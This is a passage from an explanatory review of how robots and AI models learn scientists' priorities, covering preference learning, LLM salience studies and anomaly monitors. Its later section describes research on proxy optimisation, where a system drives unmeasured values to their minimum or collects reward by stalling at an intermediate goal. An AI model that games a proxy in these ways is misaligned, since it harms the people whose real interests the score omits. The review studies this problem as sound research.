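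This work assumes that scientists can recognise an interesting image but can't write a formula for what makes it interesting. If they could, the robot would compute it. The Mars rover software AEGIS and OASIS needed engineers to design features for each field of science.

Seeking novelty avoids that work but gives operators no control over what the robot observes. *Modeling Curiosity in a Mobile Robot for Long-Term Autonomous Exploration and Monitoring* (2015) describes a swimming robot that used the same kind of scene model and moved towards whatever the model explained worst. When it was placed near a coral head surrounded by sand, it soon went to the coral and kept returning. That would suit most reef biologists, but one studying the sand could not have redirected the robot.

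### How the robot describes a scene

An image has too many pixels for a robot to learn someone's interests from a few answers, so Jamieson and colleagues propose describing each image with a *topic model*. The model groups visual patterns that tend to occur together into topics, without anyone naming them. One image might be 70% a topic that a person would call sand and 30% one they would call sponge. Because neighbouring places usually look alike, the model can also estimate the mixture in places the robot hasn't visited.

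The robot then learns a weight for each topic from the scientist's yes-or-no answers and converts the weighted sum into a probability that a place is interesting. For a simple model like this, the number of answers needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. A topic model needs few features and adds new topics much more slowly than the robot collects answers.

At every step, the simulated robot generated 50 random routes, added up the predicted interest of the unvisited places along each one, and followed the route with the highest total.

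### Choosing the next question

The obvious choice is the image whose label is most uncertain, but the answer may make no difference to where the robot goes. Jamieson and colleagues instead choose the question with the highest expected *regret*, meaning the reward the robot would lose by not knowing the answer:

value of asking = expected value of (reward of the best route given the answer − reward of the current route given the answer).

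Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot predicts six interesting observations along route 1 and four along route 2, so it plans to take route 1. Much of route 2 looks like image X, which has a 40% chance of being interesting. A "yes" would raise the prediction for route 2 to nine, three more than for route 1, while a "no" would leave the plan unchanged. Asking about X is therefore worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 observations. Image Y has a 50% chance, so its label is more uncertain, but asking about it is worth nothing because neither route crosses terrain like it.

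This is the value of information from the first section, applied to questions instead of sensor readings.

### What the robot gained in simulation

The researchers compared the regret method with three others: picking images at random, picking them at regular intervals, and picking the image expected to most reduce uncertainty about similar images. They also simulated a robot on fixed "lawnmower" paths, which sweep back and forth. Half of the experiment used 30 artificial maps, and the other half used an expert-annotated map of a real Hawaiian reef with 30 different patterns of interest laid over it. They simulated 69,120 missions of 300 steps each.

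The regret method matched or beat the other ways of choosing questions at every bandwidth, outperforming the next best by up to 17%. The method based on uncertainty predicted more accurately which parts of the map interested the scientist, but it collected less because some of what it learned was about places the robot wouldn't visit.

Steering by the answers helped more than the choice of which questions to ask. Robots that steered this way collected up to 29.7% more than robots following lawnmower paths when bandwidth was very low, and up to 230% more when it was high. The choice of question mattered least when bandwidth was very high or very low, because a robot with plenty of bandwidth can ask about nearly everything, and one with almost none reaches the end of its mission before it has learned much.

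The experiments used only a simulated scientist, who was unusually easy to learn from. Each topic had a fixed probability of being interesting, and a place's chance of being interesting was the weighted average of its topics' probabilities. The robot observed the topics without error, so its features covered everything that determined the simulated scientist's interest, apart from chance. It would have had much more trouble learning what a biologist wanted if she was looking for *diseased* coral and the topic model had grouped healthy and diseased coral together.

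### Results on real reefs

Jamieson (2024), in *Enabling Human-Multi-Robot Collaborative Visual Exploration in Underwater Environments*, extended the approach to several robots and to priorities that change during a mission. The thesis also corrects a flaw in earlier methods, which could underestimate the value of an answer because they didn't look far enough ahead. The 2020 simulation, for example, compared routes of about 25 steps, so it gave no value to an answer that would only help later in the mission. The new system found 25% to 75% more targets than baseline surveys. This time the reef maps and targets were real, but the robots were still simulated.

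Girdhar and Claus (2020), in *Co-Multi-Robotic Exploration of the Benthic Seafloor*, listed field trials and a transfer to the deep-sea vehicle Sentry among the project's steps. The group's best-known field results since then come from a different method. CUREE, a small underwater robot developed at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI), used cameras and underwater microphones to search a reef in the US Virgin Islands for places with a lot of animal life. On each of three expeditions between 2022 and 2024, it identified the same hotspot, around a large pillar coral, where fish were nearly 25 times as dense as on the rest of the reef, according to WHOI's *Autonomous underwater robot discovers hidden coral reef “hotspots”* (2026).

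In other tests on a real reef, CUREE followed sounds to their source from up to 80 metres away and tracked a barracuda to see where it kept returning. But the researchers had decided in advance that animal activity mattered, and WHOI does not describe the robot asking scientists questions during the dives. The trials show that the robot can find what its designers specified, but the evidence that a robot can learn a scientist's interests during a dive still comes from simulations.

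### Learning weights from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two observations they prefer than to judge one alone. A standard way to learn from such answers is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−c(S(A) − S(B)))),

where S is the weighted sum of an observation's features. The number c describes how closely the person's choices follow the scores. At c = 0 the choices are random, and as c grows the person almost always picks the higher score.

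In the first section's example, rock A has brightness 0.9 and oddness 0.2, and rock B has brightness 0.3 and oddness 0.8. Suppose the geologist's true weights are equally likely to be (0.7, 0.3) or (0.3, 0.7), and c = 5. Rock A scores 0.24 higher than B under the first weighting, and B scores 0.24 higher than A under the second. The geologist chooses B.

- Under the first weighting, the probability of that choice is 1 / (1 + e^1.2) = 0.23.
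- Under the second, it is 1 / (1 + e^−1.2) = 0.77.

By Bayes' rule, the second weighting now has a probability of 0.77 / (0.77 + 0.23), or 77%. Another answer of the same strength, about a different pair, would raise that to 92%, and a third pointing the other way would lower it back to 77%. The method can therefore tolerate an occasional mistaken answer, unlike a rule that discards every weighting inconsistent with any answer.

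The software learns nothing about the weights from some pairs. If rock C has features (0.9, 0.8) and rock D has (0.3, 0.2), C scores 0.6 higher than D under both weightings, so the geologist's answer doesn't change the odds between the weightings.

Comparisons also can't teach a robot whether an image is worth sending, as yes-or-no questions can. They depend only on the differences between scores, and adding 10 to every score leaves those differences unchanged, so a robot that has learned only from comparisons can tell just which image is best.

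### When no weighting explains the answer

Suppose the geologist is shown C and D and prefers D, the duller and plainer rock. D has fine layers, which the software doesn't measure. With c fixed at 5, both weightings gave this answer a probability of only 5%, but the software can't detect that the answer was unlikely under both. It compares the weightings with each other without checking whether any of them is right.

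In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues solve this by estimating c along with the weights. Suppose the software starts by assigning equal probability to c = 5 and c = 0. The choice of D has a probability of 5% if c = 5 and 50% if c = 0, so the probability that c = 0 rises to about 91%. A low c is a sign that the known features don't explain what the person is doing, so the robot shouldn't change its weights much in response.

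In the researchers' example, a robot arm carries a cup around someone's home. The person pushes the arm down because they want cups kept close to the table, but the robot's list of features people might care about doesn't include height above the table. Without the warning, the robot would treat the push as evidence about some other feature and adjust the wrong weight. The researchers tried the method on a seven-joint arm, using demonstrations recorded by people, and then ran a user study in which participants physically corrected the arm. They call the results promising, but note that the experiments covered only motion planning with few features.

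They also describe a more basic weakness. Sometimes a person wants something the robot doesn't measure, but the known features happen to explain the correction fairly well. If layered rocks at a site are usually bright, a geologist who picks them for their layers will seem to be picking them for brightness, and c will stay high. This happens more easily when the robot has many features to choose from. The only cure the researchers see is more input, and more varied input, until no single weighting can explain all of it. (A later section gives a theorem about what can happen when a score leaves out something people care about.)

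A low c is also ambiguous, because it can come from a careless answer or from a reason that wasn't measured. Operators could tell the two apart by repeating some questions. Someone who answered carelessly will probably change their answer, while someone who cares about layers will choose D again.

### Teaching the missing feature

Once the robot has detected a gap, *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) has the person teach the missing feature directly, so the robot doesn't have to infer it from another demonstration of the whole task. The person gives a *feature trace* by moving the robot from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach "distance from the laptop", they start with the arm above the laptop and move it away until they are comfortable, then repeat this in other directions and from other heights.

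The feature should be stronger at every earlier point in a trace than at every later one, so a trace with 11 points gives 55 pairs to compare. Ten such traces give 550 pairs, and another 90 pairs label all the starting points as equally strong and all the end points as equally weak. A neural network learns the feature from these 640 pairs using the Bradley–Terry formula. The robot adds the new feature with a weight of zero, then uses the correction it couldn't explain to set the weight.

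The researchers first tested this with an expert who knew how the algorithm worked and taught six features, such as keeping a coffee cup upright and staying away from a person (more so in front of them than at their side). They recorded 20 traces for each feature, or 40 for the two most complicated, and trained the network on subsets of these traces, ten times for each subset size. They then compared what it had learned with the true feature at 10,000 arm positions, many of them far from any trace. Next, they ran a user study in simulation with non-expert teachers. They report that their method needed much less human input than learning from full demonstrations, and that what it learned carried over better to new situations.

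The researchers needed a formula for each true feature to measure the error, so they could not test the method on the features it is meant for, which nobody can write down as formulas.

The network was also surprisingly hard to train on positions and orientations together, because irrelevant measurements happened to vary along with the relevant ones. The researchers gave it only positions or only orientations, depending on the feature, so somebody still had to know which kind of measurement mattered. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach so that a person can teach every feature separately before teaching the robot how to combine them.

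The same idea should work for ranking observations, since it only requires that people can put examples in order. A geologist could arrange ten images from most to least layered, which gives 45 pairwise comparisons. The ranking wouldn't help if the camera's resolution was too low to show the layers.

### Starting from one labelled image

Recent vision models reduce the need to teach features one at a time because they have already learned a very large number of them. In *Autonomous Search for Sparsely Distributed Visual Phenomena through Environmental Context Modeling*, Chen, Manderson and colleagues (2026) use DINOv2, a general-purpose model trained on images without human labels. The operator steers an underwater robot by remote control until a coral species of interest appears, then clicks on a few patches of it in one image. The software treats any later patch with similar enough DINOv2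 features as the same species.

Because the corals are sparse, the robot often has none in view to guide it. The software also samples 25 patches of the coral's surroundings from the labelled image and looks for similar surroundings elsewhere. When it finds more of the coral, it adds samples of the surroundings there, keeping only the latest 200. The robot moves to whichever neighbouring square scores highest for coral and surroundings combined.

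The researchers tested this by replaying simulated routes over about 4,000 real images of two reef sites, each 20 metres square, with three species. At one site, where a species of sea fan grew mostly on one side, the robot found 75% of it in roughly half the time needed to cover everything. In their graphs, the robot reached 75% at about 40% of the full time, when the lawnmower path had found only 10%. The gap is probably partly due to where the lawnmower path began, since starting from the other side might have reached the sea fans much earlier. At the second site, where corals grew all over, the robot's advantage was smaller, and the lawnmower path eventually found more because the robot tended to stay around nearby clusters.

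These percentages measure recall, which most tests in earlier sections could not measure. People had outlined the target corals by hand across both sites, so the researchers knew what the robot had missed.

The results barely depended on which of five images the operator labelled first. A robot that searches where the surroundings look familiar will undersample a species' less typical habitats. That is a problem if biologists want to know where the species lives, but not if they just want as many pictures as possible. The researchers had not yet run the full system on a robot.

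### Asking people or letting them set the weights

Jamieson and colleagues compared several ways of choosing questions, but didn't compare any of them with a weighting that a scientist had set by hand. Chen and colleagues came closest to this when they also tried a robot that looked for rocky ground, because biologists generally agree that corals grow on rock rather than sand. This hand-written rule did worse than every other signal they tried, including the surroundings learned from one image. But it was a single crude rule, and a marine biologist with time to refine it might have done better.

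Hand-set weights take little effort to maintain. The Perseverance team keeps one default profile for long periods, whereas a robot that learns online needs someone available to answer its questions throughout the mission. Jamieson and colleagues cite earlier methods that needed between 10 and 100 answers, and others that needed hundreds when the robot learned directly from images. In *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (2022), three people each answered 30 questions about whether an arrangement of objects met a goal. With the better of two methods, each question took about a minute, mostly because the software had to retrain, so a session lasted around half an hour. That method learned the goal well enough to perform well in a new setting.

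People are inconsistent both when they answer questions and when they set weights. The comparison model allows for contradictory answers, but someone setting weights may choose numbers that contradict their own judgment of actual rocks, and the software won't reveal it. Asking questions also spares scientists from guessing what a weight of 0.5 will do, because each answer concerns a real observation. However, the result is harder to inspect. A team can read and debate "prefer large, light targets", but they can tell little from a weight of 0.8 on the seventh topic without looking at examples of that topic.

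Interests also change. A biologist may say yes to the first 20 images of a sponge and no to the next five, having seen enough. A model that counts all the answers equally will still estimate about an 80% chance that the biologist is interested in that sponge. Giving recent answers more weight would help, but the model would then need more answers. With hand-set weights, the biologist could change one number, if sponges had their own weight.

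People can answer only the questions they are asked, and this problem is the hardest to notice. Suppose the robot in the earlier example has mistakenly given an image a 2% chance of being interesting, and a "yes" would add 20 interesting observations to its route. Asking about that image is worth 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, less than the 1.2 for image X, so the robot asks about X first. If questions with higher values keep turning up, the scientist never sees the other image and can't correct the mistake. The remedy is a form of random audit in which the robot uses, say, one question in ten to ask about an image chosen at random. This would give up some of the regret method's advantage, which was at most 17% in the simulations, but it could reveal interesting images that the model had rated too low.

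## Language and vision models that judge what is important

A biologist who no longer needs images of sponges could also tell the robot so in a sentence. Language models accept such instructions, and vision-language models apply them to images as well as text. The operator gives the model a picture, a log or a summary of sensor readings, and an instruction such as "report anything that could endanger the rover", and the model writes what it judges important. NAVI-Orbital, the JPL satellite software that takes a written prompt, is an early example in orbit.

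Nobody can look up the priority weighting in such a system. On Opportunity, a scientist who wondered why AEGIS had chosen a rock could check β. In a language model, the weighting comes from billions of numbers set during training and from the instruction, which usually leaves many priorities unspecified. A loose cable and a patch of soft sand could both endanger a rover, and the instruction above doesn't rank them. People can learn how the model ranks them only by studying what it selects.

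### What a model keeps when space runs out

Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, used summaries to infer what language models judge important. They asked models to summarise each document in up to 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words. A model with less room should drop the least important information first, so whatever remains in the 10-word summary is presumably what it ranks highest.

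They tested 13 models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, seven versions of Llama, two of OLMo, and one each of Mistral and Mixtral. The documents were 200 abstracts of clinical trials, 185 related-work sections from computational linguistics papers, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers and 90 meeting transcripts. All of this is text, most of it technical, so the study is evidence about how models rank written information, not how they would rank images, radar tracks or other sensor data.

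To compare documents with different contents, the researchers tracked between 10 and 21 questions that each kind of document usually answers, such as which condition a trial treated. For every document, a model wrote the full answer to each question and split it into separate claims. A question's score is the share of those claims that a summary contains, averaged over the documents. If the full answer has six claims and the 50-word summary contains three of them, the share for that document is 0.5.

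When summarizing clinical trial abstracts in only ten words, the models still included the study's focus and the condition being treated. They mostly left out the study design and statistical significance until they were allowed 100 words. The models didn't simply favor what trials mention most often. Only 26% of the abstracts reported adverse effects, but the summaries of those abstracts consistently included some information about those effects.

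Each model's ranking of the questions hardly changed when the researchers repeated the summaries, with an average rank correlation of 0.98. But summaries assembled at random reached 0.92, because averaging over a hundred or more documents makes almost any method look stable. A stricter measure is whether repeated summaries contain the same individual claims. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored about 0.80 for clinical trials and 0.75 for the other texts.

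Different models also had broadly similar priorities, and models from the same family didn't consistently agree more than others. *What Matters to an LLM?* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found that seven models resembled one another more than they resembled older summarising methods, but those models did cluster by family. The study counted words instead of claims, so similar phrasing could have made related models look alike. Either way, an operator's use of a second language model to check the first one's selection is a weaker check than it appears to be, since both may leave out the same things.

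### Asking the model for its priorities

Asking a model directly to rate importance is an unreliable shortcut. Trienes and colleagues had the models rate each question from 1 to 5 and compared the ratings with what the summaries had kept. The correlation averaged 0.33, ranging from 0.12 for OLMo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. The ratings were also much less stable than the summaries. When the researchers shuffled the list of questions and asked again, the correlation between a model's ratings averaged 0.45.

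They then asked 18 experts to rate the same questions. In one example, all three physicians gave a trial's significant statistical results the full 5 points. A model rated those results 4, but the summaries covered them only well enough to score 2.5 on the same scale. The physicians rated the study's implications and recommendations 2, but the summaries covered them well enough to score 4.6. One physician thought readers should work out the implications for themselves.

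Across all models and texts, the average correlation with the experts was 0.24 for the summaries and 0.32 for the ratings. The table compares the correlations for one model, GPT-4o-mini, with the experts' agreement with one another.

| Texts | Experts with one another | Random summaries with experts | GPT-4o-mini's summaries with experts | GPT-4o-mini's ratings with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
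| Meetings | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Clinical trials | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Computational linguistics | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Astrophysics | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.45 |

The astrophysicists disagreed so much that no ranking could have matched all of them well. The clinical trials give the clearest sign of a mismatch, because the physicians agreed moderately with one another, but the model's summaries matched their ratings barely better than random summaries did. The researchers acknowledge that the experts' ratings are also limited, because they record what people say is important, and the same people might have shown other priorities if they had written summaries.

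The last two columns matter most to an operator. For every kind of text, the model's ratings were closer to the experts' ratings than its summaries were. A team that approved a model after reading its list of priorities would therefore get summaries that matched the experts' ratings less closely than the list did.

Models can sometimes report accurately how much weight they give to each attribute of a choice. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) describes models that learned through extra training to give the attributes particular weights and could then state those weights. Further training made their reports more accurate. These reports could be checked because the weights were known, but for most selections by a general model there is no known answer to compare its report with.

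More recent models may match people better. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length*, used 120 web pages on which at least 12 readers had highlighted passages for themselves. When told to keep the most important fifth of the sentences, GPT-5.4 kept 38.4% of the sentences popular with readers, compared with 19.9% of other sentences of similar length and position. By the same measure, it predicted the crowd's choices about as well as a single reader did, and a word-counting method from 1958 scored roughly half as high. Both authors work for a highlighting company, and readers highlight what they want to keep, which isn't always what matters most.

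They see their result as in tension with that of Trienes and colleagues. The difference may be partly because they asked for an explicit ranking, which is closer to the earlier study's ratings than to its summaries, and the ratings had matched people better there too.

### Traffic lights on a truck

Robotics is where such models have come closest to ranking sensor data. Some Tesla drivers found that Autopilot disengaged because of switched-off traffic lights on the back of a truck, and others found that the car braked for a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. The cars had identified the objects correctly. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) calls such a scene a *semantic anomaly*, meaning that each part is familiar but the combination is not. The novelty measures tested for Mars rovers could easily miss one, because nothing in the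 picture looks unusual by itself.

Elhafsi and colleagues rebuilt these scenes in a driving simulator. Twice a second, an object detector turned the camera image into a list of phrases such as "traffic light on a truck". A language model, text-davinci-003, then judged whether anything on the list might make the car behave wrongly. The researchers compared this method with two statistical detectors. One, a relative of the RX method in the Mars tests, flags images unlike those from normal driving. The other, SCOD, estimates how uncertain the object detector is.

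| Monitor | Anomalies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 22% |
| Language model with perfect scene descriptions | 100% | 8% |
| Unusual images | 48% | 21% |
| SCOD | 30% | 7% |

One column gives the share of anomalies for which the monitor raised an alarm at any moment while the anomaly was in view, and the other gives false alarms as a share of individual frames. At two frames a second, a monitor that raised alarms at random in 22% of frames would also catch 92% of the anomalies that stayed in view for five seconds. The language model evidently did better than chance, since the detector of unusual images raised false alarms about as often but caught only half as many anomalies. Still, a rate of 22% means a false alarm roughly every two seconds, and at ordinary traffic lights the rate was 46%.

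Perfect scene descriptions removed most of these errors, so the object detector was responsible for much of the problem. It sometimes described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard, and the language model had no image to check this against. The language model also caught only 9% of the detector's mistakes, compared with 80% for SCOD at a similar rate of false alarms. A car would need both kinds of monitor because they detect different problems.

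In a second experiment, a simulated robot arm had to put blocks into bowls with another object on the table. People judged whether that object could be confused with a block or bowl, and the language model agreed in 86% of the confusing cases and 84% of the harmless ones. One of its mistakes involved a light brown hat beside an orange bowl, whose colours look similar but have dissimilar names. The arm also failed in about 30% of attempts with no extra object, so agreement with human intuition wasn't enough to predict failures.

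### How well such monitors work now

Newer systems usually give the image directly to a vision-language model, so they don't need the list of phrases. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that these models raise many false alarms when given a single image and far fewer when given a video. In one false alarm, the model classified the robot as failing because the task was unfinished and time had run out. On a box-closing task, a separate detector of erratic movements caught 99% of the failures. Adding the vision-language model brought this to 100% but raised false alarms to 13%, so it helped little on this task. The model is meant to catch a different kind of failure, in which the robot moves smoothly but makes no progress.

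A vision-language model can also check what another detector flags. In *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026), a statistical detector flags anything unusual, and the model then judges whether it matters. For example, someone walking past in the background is unusual but harmless, while a spilled cup is a failure. Adding the model removed some false alarms but caused a few failures to be missed. This seems a sensible use of the model's general knowledge, although the model can't catch anything the detector overlooks.

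*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) reports a small test in which its monitor for autonomous ships caught every anomaly and raised false alarms on about 4% of ordinary images. The researchers had edited the hazards into the pictures, which may have made them easier to spot. The system processes one image every second or two, so a 4% rate would mean a false alarm every 25 to 50 seconds if the errors were spread evenly. Each alarm starts a safety manoeuvre that lasts until a person takes control.

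Models do worse on subtler material. On *CAVE* (2025), a benchmark of odd situations in real photographs, the best model, GPT-4o, had an F1 score of 57%. *I-FailSense* (2025) found that GPT-4o, without extra training, was close to chance at telling whether a robot had followed its instruction. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may well do better on both.

### Whether the selection follows the instruction

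These models are attractive mainly because operators can change the priorities by rewriting a sentence. Operators can also set conditions that a weighted sum can't express. For example, the instruction "Choose bedrock if there is any, otherwise a loose rock, and soil only as a last resort" would address AEGIS's problem with light soil, provided the model can tell the three apart.

Some systems let users define what to look for. *AnyAnomaly* (Ahn, Jo and colleagues, 2025) flags video frames that contain an event the user has typed in, with no retraining. *Language-Assisted Feature Transformation for Anomaly Detection* (Yun, Ha and colleagues, 2025) uses a written description to change which features make an image count as abnormal. Both papers report that this helps find what the user wants. But finding a named event is easier than reordering a set of observations when the operator's priorities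 change. No published study seems to have varied an operator's stated priorities and measured whether a model's ranking of sensor data changed to match.

The closest experiment concerns web research. In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, Sharma and Suchdev (2026) asked two agents, one built on an OpenAI model and one on an Anthropic model, to compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses. One version of the prompt asked for special attention to growth, one asked for special attention to resilience, and one named no priority. Each agent ran each version six times. Of the 24 reports whose prompts named a priority, 21 focused on it.

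However, the agents interpreted "growth" differently when asked to focus on it. All four of the OpenAI agent's reports that named a winner on growth chose Microsoft, after allowing for risk, while both of the Anthropic agent's chose Alphabet because it was growing faster. A user who read only one report would have no reason to suspect that "growth" could be interpreted another way, and "interesting rocks" is at least as ambiguous.

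The priority also had less effect on what the agents looked at than on what they wrote. The OpenAI agent's search terms overlapped by 43% on average, whether two runs had the same priority or different ones. The Anthropic agent's searches shifted somewhat, but neither agent's sources changed detectably. With six runs per version, the study could have missed small differences. If a spacecraft's model behaved the same way, it might write a report about the new priority but select the same observations as before.

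### Changes that nobody asked for

The wording of an instruction can also change what a model selects, even when the operator's priorities stay the same. Nakayashiki and Watanabe tried two instructions on the same pages. When asked to rank sentences by importance, the model matched readers' highlights about twice as well as when asked which sentences a typical reader would highlight. Most people would have guessed the opposite, so an operator can't rely on common sense to choose between two reasonable wordings.

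More specific prompts can help. According to *Unlocking Vision-Language Models for Video Anomaly Detection via Fine-Grained Prompting* (2025), naming concrete acts such as punching can lead a model to correctly classify a video as abnormal. This is useful for security cameras, but scientists hoping for unexpected observations can't name them in advance.

The order of the observations matters too. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), the vision-language model Qwen chose the best of several generated images for each of 300 prompts. When the researchers showed it the same images in three different orders, its choice changed for 59.7% of the prompts, and it favoured images near the start. Content still had some influence. The images it chose had an average human rating of 0.770, compared with 0.730 for random choices and 0.929 for the best available, which is about a fifth of the possible gain over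 random choice. *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025) reports an extreme case in which DeepSeek's Janus Pro model, given two pictures joined into one, consistently picked the second as more interesting.

Position within a long text may have a similar effect. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) reports that models summarising novels emphasised the endings more than human summarisers did. A model that summarised a rover's log the same way would emphasise the afternoon more than the morning.

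Even a description of the user can change a model's choices. *Visual Interestingness Decoded* reports that when GPT-4o was told to answer as a person of a given gender, age and continent, its choices changed for stereotyped pictures such as a blue car or a pink flower. Telling a model "You are a geologist" might likewise lead it to choose what people commonly think geologists like.

Operators could use images they already have to measure how much a model's selection depends on the priority it is given. Suppose a model selects 10 images out of 100, so that two random selections would share one on average. The team runs it with one priority in two different wordings, then with a different priority, and shuffles the images each time. If the selections for the two wordings share eight images and the selections for the two priorities share three, changing the priority has more effect than rephrasing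 it. If both pairs share five, it has no more effect. The team would still need people to choose their own ten images under each priority for comparison, because a model can respond consistently to an instruction it has misunderstood.

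## Why a passed test can hide a mismatch

A model that chooses nearly the same ten images as the geologists may still disagree with them about the next hundred. The score it uses to rank images may leave out something that made no difference in the test, or several weightings may fit the ten choices equally well. Once the system is in use, its operators mostly see what it selects, and explanations of its choices may not describe how it made them.

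### When the score leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse a robot that changes the world to raise a *proxy*, a score that covers only some of the attributes a person cares about. They assume that the person always prefers more of every attribute and that the attributes compete for a limited resource, so the robot eventually has to lower one to raise another. It continues until the proxy is as high as possible.

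Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. To represent users' limited attention, the squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. The designers include revenue and engagement in the proxy but leave out diversity, which is costly to measure, and well-being, which is extremely hard to measure. The table follows the system from an invented starting point.

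| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

A test halfway through would have shown the proxy and utility rising together. But each further increase in revenue uses more of the limit than the last. Raising revenue from 1 to 2 uses 3 units, while raising it from 6 to 7 uses 13, so the loss in diversity and well-being eventually exceeds the gain from revenue.

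The first theorem states that if the robot settles in a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy will be at its minimum. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score better.

The second theorem assumes that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility, the possible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set.) Under this assumption, the robot will end up at or below any given level of utility, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds whichever attributes the designers omit and however the robot optimises. In the table, the loss is limited because diversity and well-being cannot fall below 0.

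Ranking systems usually don't meet all these assumptions. A rover doesn't change rocks by ranking them. At worst, it never measures a type of rock that its score ignores, so the loss is limited to the value of the observations it misses. That loss is small if the rover measures soil instead of a loose rock, but enormous if a system misses a pedestrian or the only sign of life. Qualities the score omits also don't always compete with those it includes. If bright rocks usually have layers, a rover that selects for brightness will find layers too, until it reaches a place where brightness no longer indicates layers, just as lightness stopped indicating outcrop for AEGIS.

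When a scoring formula leaves out something scientists value, collecting more data can make the omission worse. Suppose a lander's score counts only swimming organisms, although scientists also value glowing cells, and the lander can transmit 50 recordings. If it collects 60 recordings, 40 with swimmers and 20 with only glowing cells, it sends all 40 with swimmers and ten with only glowing cells. If it collects 600 in the same proportions, it sends 50 with swimmers and none with only glowing cells. Test results from the first batch could look acceptable, and a test against the system's own formula, like the one for OWLS, could give a perfect result on both batches.

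One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to keep the omitted attributes at their current level, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. A ranking system could similarly reserve part of its link for observations that the score ignores, just as the priority bins on OWLS can reserve part of the link for each instrument. This works for qualities that operators can name, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is difficult to protect a large and unknown set.

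The other remedy is for the designers to update the proxy regularly, so that it contains the attributes that currently offer the most utility per unit of resource. In the table these are revenue and engagement at first, but midway all four attributes are equal and the designers should stop. Improvement is guaranteed only if the robot works slowly compared with the updates and never wastes resources. If it might waste them, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

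A proxy can also fail by giving a small reward for the wrong thing. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a robot gets a large reward for reaching a goal, then nothing for a long time. If the proxy also gives a twentieth of that reward for waiting at a useful stage along the way, the robot gets more reward by staying there. This is a problem for systems that plan over time, such as a robot that gets a small reward for reaching a good viewpoint.

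### Weightings that a test can't tell apart

A score can use all the right features, weight them wrongly, and still pass a test. In this hypothetical example, a score combines brightness and layering, and the software may have learned either of two weightings.

| Rock | Brightness | Layering | Score with weights (0.8, 0.2) | Score with weights (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
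| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| E | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.26 |

Suppose the test contains only the first four rocks and the geologists rank them A, B, C, D. Both weightings produce that order, so both get a perfect score. Then the rover finds rock E, which is bright but has almost no layers. The first weighting ranks it second and the second ranks it last. A rover that can measure only two rocks would choose A and E with the first weighting, but A and B with the second.

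A larger test wouldn't necessarily help. Each of the first four rocks is both brighter and more layered than the next, so any two positive weights produce the same order, as they would for a thousand more rocks with this pattern. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies the general problem. When software infers what people value from their choices or demonstrations, several answers often fit equally well, even with unlimited data.

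The ambiguity can be harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that finding the true answer is unnecessary if all the plausible answers lead to the same result. For example, either weighting works where bright rocks always have layers.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten models trained on the same human preferences to score a language model's answers. The models gave identical answers different scores, and not only because some models scored everything higher. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) warns that a model can predict people's preferences accurately in a test and still produce poor results when another system optimises for its scores.

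Checking which feature the software relies on most may not reveal a mismatch either. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) report in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are correlated, retraining the same model from a different random start can reverse which one appears more important. They found such unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging over at least 25 retrained models makes the ranking stable, but correlated features can then only be ranked as tied. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers. A computer checked its proofs, which confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions fit a particular model.

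A better approach is to keep every weighting that fits the operators' answers. *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations* (2012) calls one option *necessarily preferred* to another if it is at least as good under all of these weightings. To check a pair, the software searches for a compatible weighting that reverses their order. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) sets out the calculation. No positive weights put B above A. But E ranks above C whenever brightness has more than about 43% of the total weight, so the geologists should compare those two rather than more rocks like the first four. If they prefer C, the software can rule out the first weighting.

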